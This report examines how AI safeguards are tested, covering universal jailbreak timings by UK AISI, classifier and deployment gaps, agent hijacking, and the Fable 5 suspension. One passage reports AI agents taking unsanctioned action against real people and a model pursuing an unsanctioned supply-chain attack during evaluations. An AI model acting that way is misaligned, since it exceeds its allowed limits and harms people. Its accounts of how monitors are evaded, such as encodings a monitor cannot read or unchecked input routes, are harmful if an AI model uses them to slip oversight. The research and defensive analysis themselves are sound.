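The institutes reached agreements with more companies. UK AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On 5 May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing. The same day, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said CAISI's earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the government's AI plan. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part.

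By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST gave no results for them in the announcement, but said that companies frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a model shows what the underlying system can do, but not whether the safeguards would stop someone from misusing it, so not all of the evaluations tested safeguards.

Giving testers models without safeguards also carries risks. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and described changes to its evaluation security. Companies may now want stronger assurances before sharing models this way.

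OpenAI gave UK AISI more detailed access for GPT-5.6 than it had before. The institute received the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt, and the monitor's reasoning. Four private red-teaming organisations also received the live feedback and the monitor's reasoning. This kind of inside access was therefore no longer limited to governments, and a company could get a similarly demanding test from a firm it had hired.

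OpenAI also began publishing UK AISI's main findings about its cyber safeguards when it released a model. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had taken a few hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many turns. In July, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported attacks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

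These reports are much less favorable to OpenAI than its own 2025 account, but they don't show that its safeguards deteriorated. The earlier work concerned biology, and hacking is harder to police because defenders and attackers often need the same help. On difficult test sets for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of what it should have caught in cybersecurity, compared with 94.8% in biology. The sets are not directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with hacking being harder to police.

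After UK AISI's attack in the April test, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied for retesting had a configuration problem. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repairs worked. He accepted that they might have worked, and that monitoring and bans gave further protection. But he objected that a private company was "grading its own homework" and had no obligation to listen to the institutes.

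OpenAI did report that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. But blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding people who can adapt them, as UK AISI's testers could have done in a retest. UK AISI later broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, despite repairs between rounds, which suggests that it might well have broken the updated GPT-5.5 safeguards too.

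A successful retest would not have settled Hashim's wider complaint, because OpenAI would still have decided what to do with the result. It released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that broad access benefited defenders more than attackers, since its tests suggested that current models were better at finding and fixing software flaws than at reliably attacking well-defended targets without help. If that is right, a safeguard stack with known universal jailbreaks may be acceptable for one model and unacceptable for a more capable successor. UK AISI's safeguard tests can measure how easily the stack breaks, but the release decision also depends on what the model could do for an attacker afterwards, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

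## How many expert hours a universal jailbreak takes

UK AISI measures the strength of a safeguard stack by how long its experts must work to find a universal jailbreak. Published times range from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, depending on both the system and the kind of harm.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute's red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). With these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

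The institute's best-known comparison is between two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers tried to get both to help with biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, after which the model complied with 98% of the requests. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a complex new attack, which got the model to comply with 89%. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, hence the "40x" in the institute's summary.

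The two times measure different work, however. The 10 minutes cover only the use of an attack that was already public and that, according to Davies, his team already knew, whereas the seven hours include inventing one. If the public attack had also taken seven hours to invent, then inventing an attack would have become no harder in those six months, and the whole improvement would be in resistance to public attacks. That would still be valuable, because someone without much skill will probably start with whatever is online. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one on the later system.

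Luck could also account for part of the gap, since each time comes from a single search. If search times follow an exponential distribution, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of at least 42 in about 5% of comparisons, and by a factor of at least ten in about 18%. The institute also presents the pair as an example rather than an average, and a large gap is easier to find when there are many pairs to choose from. But luck doesn't explain why the later system required a new attack.

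### Differences between harms, companies and kinds of access

The institute published three more comparisons, again without naming the models.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models, kind of request not specified | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

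The comparison within one model is the most informative, because the company and the model's general ability are the same while the protection for each kind of request differs. Some monitors cover a single subject, such as biology, and don't stop requests about anything else. The AI Security Institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, since a strict filter there blocks less legitimate work.

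This gap helps explain why public impressions of jailbreaking conflict. Davies points out that a model can look very robust in its system card while people on social media quickly get it to write something toxic. Both observations can be accurate if the card covers biology and the posts are about other topics.

Protection varies even within a subject. The institute's testers found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A figure of five hours for biological misuse is therefore the time needed for an attack that works across the subject, though some individual requests may need no attack.

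The institute attributes differences between companies mainly to how much they spend on building and testing defences, and to which products they protect with their best safeguards. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect. Users can cheaply train away a model's refusals and choose not to run a separate monitor. The developer also can't fix weaknesses after release, because it no longer controls the copies. Fine-tuning access, which lets customers train a hosted model further, can create similar weaknesses in closed models.

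### Do more capable models resist better?

To test whether more capable models recognise manipulation more often, the institute took attacks from a public competition on AI agents, run with Gray Swan, and compared each model's resistance to them with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A straight-line fit gave an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

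R² is the share of the variation in models' resistance that a straight-line relationship with their GPQA scores accounts for. It runs from 0, where the line doesn't help predict resistance, to 1, where it predicts every model's resistance exactly. Here it is 0.097, or 9.7%, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.097, or about 0.31.

Such a weak link between GPQA and resistance scores is of little use for prediction. Suppose models' resistance scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Guessing the average for every model would typically be wrong by about 10 points. Taking each model's GPQA score into account would reduce the typical error only to 10 × √(1 − 0.097), or 9.5 points.

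An R² of 0.097 is compatible with capability having some effect, and Davies describes the trend as positive but far too weak to produce anything like the 40-fold change. The data also mix models from six companies, so differences in how much each company invests could hide a stronger link within one company's models. The attacks covered many kinds of malicious request, so the result may not carry over to a subject with its own classifiers.

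OpenAI's later tests of its own models fit the institute's finding. Without the other safeguards, GPT-5.5 responded safely to 95.8% of severe biology requests. Its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so for 94.3%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. GPT-6 Astra then reached 99.8%, after OpenAI changed its training specifically to improve robustness.

Greater capability can even help an attacker. If the main model understands an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read, the attacker and the model can both write in it, and the monitor won't notice the harmful conversation. The AI Security Institute suggests this as a possible reason why a stronger model with unchanged defences may be easier to attack than its predecessor.

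### The 2026 figures

The main figures from 2026 are for hacking, not biology. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same time for UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. That jailbreak also covered long tasks, so it had to keep working at every step, which is a stricter requirement than getting answers to separate questions.

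It isn't clear whether the six hours are one person's working time. When the New York Times reporter visited, four experts were attacking an unnamed chatbot together, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts. If four people had worked on GPT-5.5 for all six hours, the total would be 24 expert hours.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that UK AISI's universal cyber jailbreaks were "often developed within hours". Someone without the testers' inside access would probably need longer. But the testers kept finding new attacks quickly after OpenAI responded to earlier ones, which is better evidence of how many weaknesses remained than one quick success would be.

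These figures may reflect a large improvement in defences against hacking since the 2025 tests. If the 10-minute result for other misuse in those tests came from hacking requests, six hours would be 36 times as long. But the institute doesn't specify the requests, and the models probably differ. The timing would fit the institute's view that investment drives robustness, because OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after that.

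The expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak did not visibly increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. "Within hours" could mean two hours or twenty, and the testers had better access when they tested GPT-5.6, so the safeguards could have become stronger or weaker.

### What an expert hour leaves out

Testers improve between models, so the time they need to find a jailbreak can stay the same even when the safeguards have become harder to break. OpenAI's private red-teaming firms have worked on many launches, and OpenAI says they build up techniques and knowledge of its safeguards. Davies likewise says that his team has answered every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. If a team takes six hours on both an old and a new system but has become twice as fast in between, the new system would have taken it 12 hours at its earlier speed.

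The hours spent on one model also exclude work that testers did earlier. Suppose a team spends 200 hours building an attack tool and then breaks ten models with it in five hours each. The team would report five hours per model, but the average is 25 hours when the time spent building the tool is included. Five hours is the right figure for an attacker who already has the tool, while someone who has to build it would need 205 hours for the first success.

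Automation replaces expert time with computing time, which a count of expert hours leaves out. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip, converted to a standard chip model) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and even the best attack at first succeeded on only 10% of hacking tasks. UK AISI's testers, who combine manual and automated methods, often needed only hours of their own time to find attacks that could sustain long hacking tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because UK AISI's testers had detailed feedback and nobody has published how much computing time they used. But they do show that even a very large automated search may not match what experts can find.

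The time to first success also reveals little about how many other weaknesses a system has. One system might have a single weakness that a tester happens to find early, while another has 50 that are all hard to find. The first would look weaker, even though one repair could make it much stronger. Timing the search again after each repair would help distinguish the two systems.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with an automated attacker that tries to jailbreak the model over several turns and adapts to its answers. It measured some results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

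The budget matters because even a model that refuses most requests can fail if an attacker gets enough attempts. OpenAI reports that, on its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, Astra would refuse all eight of eight attempts about 49% of the time (0.915⁸), compared with about 1.5% for Sol. Astra would refuse all of 50 attempts only about 1% of the time. Attempts are not independent in practice, because an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it.

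A company can run the same automated attacker on old and new models, which removes the effect of testers' learning. But the attacker can only find the kinds of attack it was built to search for. The budget test also covered only the model, not the full stack.

### One team's hours and a crowd's hours

UK AISI's seven hours and the 1,736 hours that bounty participants spent on Anthropic's probe cascade without a universal success measure different things. UK AISI counts the time a skilled team takes to reach its first success, while a bounty total adds together everyone's time, including that of people who had little chance of succeeding.

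Suppose 200 people attack a system for ten hours each, and only one of them, who is as good as UK AISI's testers, finds a universal jailbreak, after seven hours. The organiser could report that it took 2,000 hours and the winner that it took seven, and both would be telling the truth. If participants in Anthropic's bounty had averaged one universal jailbreak per seven hours, their 1,736 hours would have produced about 250. The systems were different and UK AISI often had inside access, but the actual count was so far below 250 that an average bounty hour is unlikely to be nearly as productive as an expert hour.

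The crowd's figure is more useful for judging how often ordinary attackers might succeed, although bounty participants are usually more skilled. The expert figure is better for judging what a professional group could do. It is also better when one person can sell or publish an attack, because the quickest attacker then determines how long the safeguards hold against everyone.

### Improving and still breakable

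Safeguards can be improving even if every system can still be broken, because improvement can mean that a successful attack takes more expert hours. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist skilled people with tools. Those people can still open a better safe, but they need more time.

The evidence that every system can be broken is strong. The institute broke every system it tested through the end of 2025, and in 2026 it broke GPT-5.5 and every version of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards that it tested. But testers who keep going until they succeed will eventually break any system that has a weakness, so an unbroken run of successes can't show whether the work is getting harder, and only the time each break takes can.

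The evidence of improvement is good only for biological misuse of the best-defended closed models, where a known attack was no longer enough and experts had to spend hours on a new one. For hacking, the six hours on GPT-5.5 suggest progress, but there is no earlier figure for the same requests. The institute has seen much less improvement in open-weight models. These findings don't justify extending the 40-fold figure to AI products in general, or assuming that another six months brought another 40-fold increase.

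Adding even a few hours to a jailbreak helps, in the AI Security Institute's view, because the delay gives governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Its report cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind proprietary ones. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, an attacker can use that model instead, so the hours needed to break the closed one no longer offer much protection.

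## Faults found outside the model and its classifiers

The time experts need to find a jailbreak measures how hard it is to fool a model and its classifiers. An attacker can skip that work if the product never sends a message to the classifier, or keeps showing an answer after the classifier has flagged it. Both faults have occurred in real systems. Component tests tend to miss them because researchers send conversations to the classifier and read its output directly, bypassing the software that normally does both.

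### 128 tokens too many

One report in Anthropic's 2024 bounty seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced its success to the software that delivered Claude's answers. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 English words, after the flag. That was enough for several of the specific facts the rubric counted.

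A test on stored conversations would have scored the classifier's verdicts as correct. The fault was in the product, which let through 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. A better classifier wouldn't have fixed this, because if it had flagged the answer sooner, the 128 extra tokens would just have come from an earlier part of the answer.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count the report as a universal jailbreak, and they concluded that red-teamers should test the deployment software as well as the classifiers. Excluding the report is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker who receives harmful text doesn't care which component let it through. The bounty's null result therefore applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole system that participants attacked.

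### Text that the monitors never saw

During its work on OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, UK AISI found product configurations that let people input or extract malicious content without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the configurations and said that the end-to-end part of the testing had been especially useful.

OpenAI hasn't described the configurations. In general, text can enter a product through a typed message, an uploaded file or a web page that a tool fetches, and developers have to connect each of these to the monitor. If they miss one, the monitor can't catch harmful text that arrives that way, even if it catches every harmful conversation in its test set. An outsider without UK AISI's inside access would probably have taken longer to find the gaps. But using one might take less skill than a jailbreak, because the attacker doesn't have to disguise the text from the monitor.

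According to VentureBeat, FAR.AI's testers found only three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent in 40 hours, but they warned that its safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. If blocking and account bans both depend on flags from the same monitor, one missing connection disables both.

### Eleven months without classifiers

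In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that if an infrastructure failure took down its output classifiers and Claude kept answering harmful queries, it would consider this "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period in which universal jailbreaks were available. When a classifier goes down, a product can either fail closed, returning an error, or fail open, answering without the classifier. Measuring the classifier's accuracy doesn't show which will happen.

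Anthropic didn't explain why an outage would be worse, but other parts of the same document suggest a reason. During an outage, an attacker could use a universal jailbreak from the internet and would probably get better answers than with the jailbreaks people have found against the classifiers.

Anthropic expected such outages to be rare, but a much longer lapse was already under way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure in its next risk report, in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a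 reviewer.

The classifiers worked and could have passed tests throughout those months. Bounty participants could not have noticed the gap, because Anthropic gave them a version of Claude with the classifiers switched on. To catch this kind of fault, Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to Claude on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and checked that all three blocked the same content. But this check did not cover the contractor platforms, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its February assessment had not treated them as a source of risk.

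Outside vendors had screened the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic concluded that someone planning a biological attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

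This is good evidence against open misuse by ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence about a red-teamer with malicious intent, whose conversations would be among the 378. Finding no harmful transcripts in a random sample of 30 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 34 in that group. Sonnet could also have missed harmful requests with harmless-looking wording.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it now thinks other undiscovered faults of this kind are more likely, and it has raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

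In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a second fault in the same platforms, which a few contractors had exploited to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. For about two weeks, they could also use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks by then.

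### A 99% classifier with a 2% gap

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the harmful exchanges it reads, and 2% of a product's traffic takes a route that the classifier doesn't see. If attackers use the routes in the same proportions as everyone else, the share of harmful exchanges that get through is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0298

The product therefore catches about 97% of harmful exchanges, and two-thirds of its misses come from the small unchecked route. But attackers can choose that route, and if a share q of harmful exchanges takes it, the share that gets through is 0.01 + 0.99q.

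| Harmful exchanges sent by the unchecked route | Get through with a 99% classifier | Get through with a 99.9% classifier | Get through with a 99% classifier and the route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Once attackers know about the gap, the system is limited by the catch rate on its weakest route, which here is zero. Cutting the classifier's misses tenfold therefore achieves almost nothing. The unprotected route's 2% share of traffic also stops mattering, because a route with 0.01% would serve attackers equally well.

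The example leaves out the other layers of defense. Attackers would first have to find the route, and they might still meet refusals or lose their accounts. But public jailbreaks can get past many refusals, and the setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms had also turned off the records that account enforcement depends on.

A company can easily detect a gap of this kind on a route it knows about, though listing every route is harder. It can send a prompt that the classifier reliably catches and see whether the product blocks it. If the classifier checks no requests on that route, one prompt is enough. If the product skips the check for only 1% of requests, about 300 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Testing a route this way takes far less work than searching for a universal jailbreak.

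### When the user is the victim

In a misuse case, the user is the attacker and wants harmful help from the product. US CAISI's July 2025 test of ChatGPT agent instead concerned agent hijacking, in which the user is the victim. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that an AI agent may read, causing the agent to take harmful actions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page without knowing that the page contains instructions for the agent to do something else.

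CAISI's team studied ChatGPT agent before release and attacked it afterwards. They found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because the product's other security measures blocked them. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

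Testing the parts separately could easily have missed this. A security reviewer might have dismissed the vulnerabilities, as CAISI first did, and someone testing only the model might have found that it could be hijacked without learning how much damage this could do. In a public competition that CAISI later analysed, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Such a competition is good for comparing models, but it won't normally reveal a flaw in the software around a particular product.

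CAISI's 50% figure does not measure how easily someone could misuse ChatGPT agent. No one would expect a biology monitor to catch the attack, because taking over a stranger's session doesn't involve biology. The case is relevant to misuse testing only as an example of method, since it took people skilled in both security and AI to see how the weaknesses could be combined.

A company can repair ordinary software quickly. In June 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* explains that an employee who fell for a single phishing message could unknowingly launch an agent under the attacker's control. The flaw was a case of cross-site request forgery, a long-known web weakness in which a victim's browser sends a request the victim never intended. According to SecurityWeek's Kevin Townsend, OpenAI learned of it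 on 4 June and had fixed it by 8 June. By contrast, Anthropic said in February 2026 that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

Faults like these don't fit well into the categories that companies use for jailbreaks. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model in its draft severity scale for hacking. Assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating if combining it with other known flaws makes it materially worse, which would cover a chain like CAISI's if it were used for misuse. But a route with no classifier may not need an unusual prompt, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

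### What companies have published about other routes

Most bounties covered a single product or a special access route. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that theirs tested only a chatbot with preset questions. Published evidence about other routes is patchy.

The clearest routine check covers models resold through cloud companies. Anthropic sends identical prompts to three platforms, which should reveal any platform that blocks less than the others. However, Anthropic reports no results, and the check can't detect a weakness that all three platforms share.

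Outside red-teamers have attacked GPT-5 through the developer API, but less is public about customers who train a model further or have permission to use it without classifiers. Anthropic says it filters customers' training data for harmful content and runs automated tests on the resulting models, except in a few low-risk cases where it has agreed to turn these tools off. In February 2026, it allowed a major life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its real-time classifiers. A few hundred other users also had exemptions, as did people with security clearances who used its product for classified US government networks.

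Someone who stole the API key of a user exempt from the classifiers would not need a jailbreak to get past them. Anthropic vets exempt customers, monitors their use and searches for leaked keys. Since November 2025, it has also granted exemptions in large organisations to individuals instead of the whole organisation. But its public account of these measures doesn't mention any exercise in which testers tried to obtain an exemption by deception or steal one.

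Tests of files, images and tools have produced few usable figures on misuse. Participants in the 2024 bounty tried putting text in images, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how often this worked. VentureBeat's list of attacks on ChatGPT agent includes instructions hidden in web pages and in documents reached through a Google Drive connector, with no published success rate for the connector. These hidden instructions target the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on the company's browser agent that also target the user. Testing such attacks can still help against misuse if it reveals that a monitor doesn't check what a tool retrieves, because a malicious user could exploit the same gap.

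Long agent sessions have received more attention since 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agent tasks with many steps within days. The longer tasks seem to have been harder to attack. CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks partly by "depth", meaning whether they work for one exchange, a conversation or a long stretch of independent work by an agent.

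OpenAI has continued its automated attacks on Atlas since launch. Anthropic ties its new bounties to classifier changes, so they could miss a fault introduced elsewhere, such as a new tool whose output bypasses the monitor. Anthropic also periodically inventories its models across its products, which is closer to what is needed, provided the list includes internal and contractor systems.

Red-teaming every combination in depth would be impractical. In February 2026, Anthropic listed four models under its stronger safeguards. With three platforms, four input types (typed text, files, images and tool results), and short and long sessions, that makes 96 combinations. Repeating the 1,736-hour bounty on each would take about 167,000 hours. Sending 300 known harmful prompts through each would take 28,800 prompts, about a seventh of the queries in that bounty. A company could therefore search one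 combination thoroughly for new jailbreaks and run only the 300 prompts on the others.

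## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, saying that its testers had found no universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government restricted the model over a reported jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow, and the company switched it off for every user until 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model.

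### Testing before launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, but offered Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. API developers get a refusal unless they set up this fallback, according to the two models' system card (Anthropic, 2026).

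Several outside groups attacked the cyber safeguards before launch. The system card and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* report their results.

| Testers | Target and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on specific, simpler tasks |
| Participants in a private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
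| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards, five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, no universal jailbreak |
| An unnamed partner | Final version, single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers |
| UK AISI | Final version, about two days | A jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then harmful tool use over several steps, but no complete long task |

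Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak depends on how much a jailbreak must do to count as universal. At launch, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (software that runs a model through a task) that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. UK AISI's attack worked on questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but could not complete a long hacking task, so Anthropic described it as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The attack might still be enough for someone who only wanted answers to separate questions.

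The bounty result is weak evidence by itself. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one turning up as often as about every 330 hours. UK AISI made its progress in about two days, but it warned that its testing window was short and its methods were new, so that time doesn't measure Fable's robustness relative to other models. Two of the other groups attacked Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards added, which tests the classifiers but not what a more capable model would do once an attack got past them.

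The clearest sign of improvement came from Anthropic's own automated attacker, which succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 400 turns per task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. But most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says they don't represent real hacking.

Anthropic said the US government also took part in the red-teaming. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said officials had approved the release.

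### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, which NewsTimes (2026) quotes, required the company to get a licence before it gave any "foreign person" access to the Mythos or Fable models. The requirement covered foreign persons in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

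The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on one company by notifying it directly. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because people normally use AI models remotely and export rules don't control remote access.

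Restricting access by nationality makes sense given Lutnick's stated concern about foreign intelligence services. It makes less sense as a response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the bypass just as well. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass and went only to vetted organisations.

### What Amazon's researchers showed

Anthropic confirmed Amazon's role when the suspension ended. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

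The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the research and described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

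Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, while Anthropic acknowledges that one output demonstrated an exploit. Both descriptions could be correct, because programmers often check a repair with a test that triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new code. Triggering the flaw in the old code is already a basic demonstration of it.

Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic disclosed the exploit code on 30 June.

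Some press reports described a much more serious failure. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. FOX Business didn't name the five companies or describe the evidence. As Fortune (2026) noted, this report contradicts Moussouris's account, in which the technique did not unlock Mythos's ability to autonomously find several flaws and chain them into an attack.

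### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic mainly argued that the researchers got nothing from Fable that they couldn't have got elsewhere. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5.

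These results are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little help, but they are weaker evidence about the technique itself. Known or planted flaws make a model's answers easy to check, but testing on them reveals little about whether the same approach would uncover a difficult flaw that nobody has found. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't report trying the technique on harder targets. A test on difficult, unpublished vulnerabilities would have addressed the government's worry much more directly.

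Most outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". This part of their defense conflicts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model.

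Fewer people had examined the evidence than had signed. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the research and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. Anthropic chose her and gave her the document. She has said the company isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She also serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Her account is the best independent evidence available, but it is one person's reading of an unpublished report.

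The government never published a technical case. An unnamed senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem led to the controls, and others thought the company could have avoided them by engaging more seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. If the official is right, the order was partly a response to Anthropic's conduct, and showing that the jailbreak was minor would not have answered the complaint.

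Officials had a reasonable argument for acting before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. A foreign intelligence service could use stronger hacking tools as soon as it had them, and a technique may be able to do more than a successful demonstration shows. But this argument applies to any unexplained bypass of any powerful model. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

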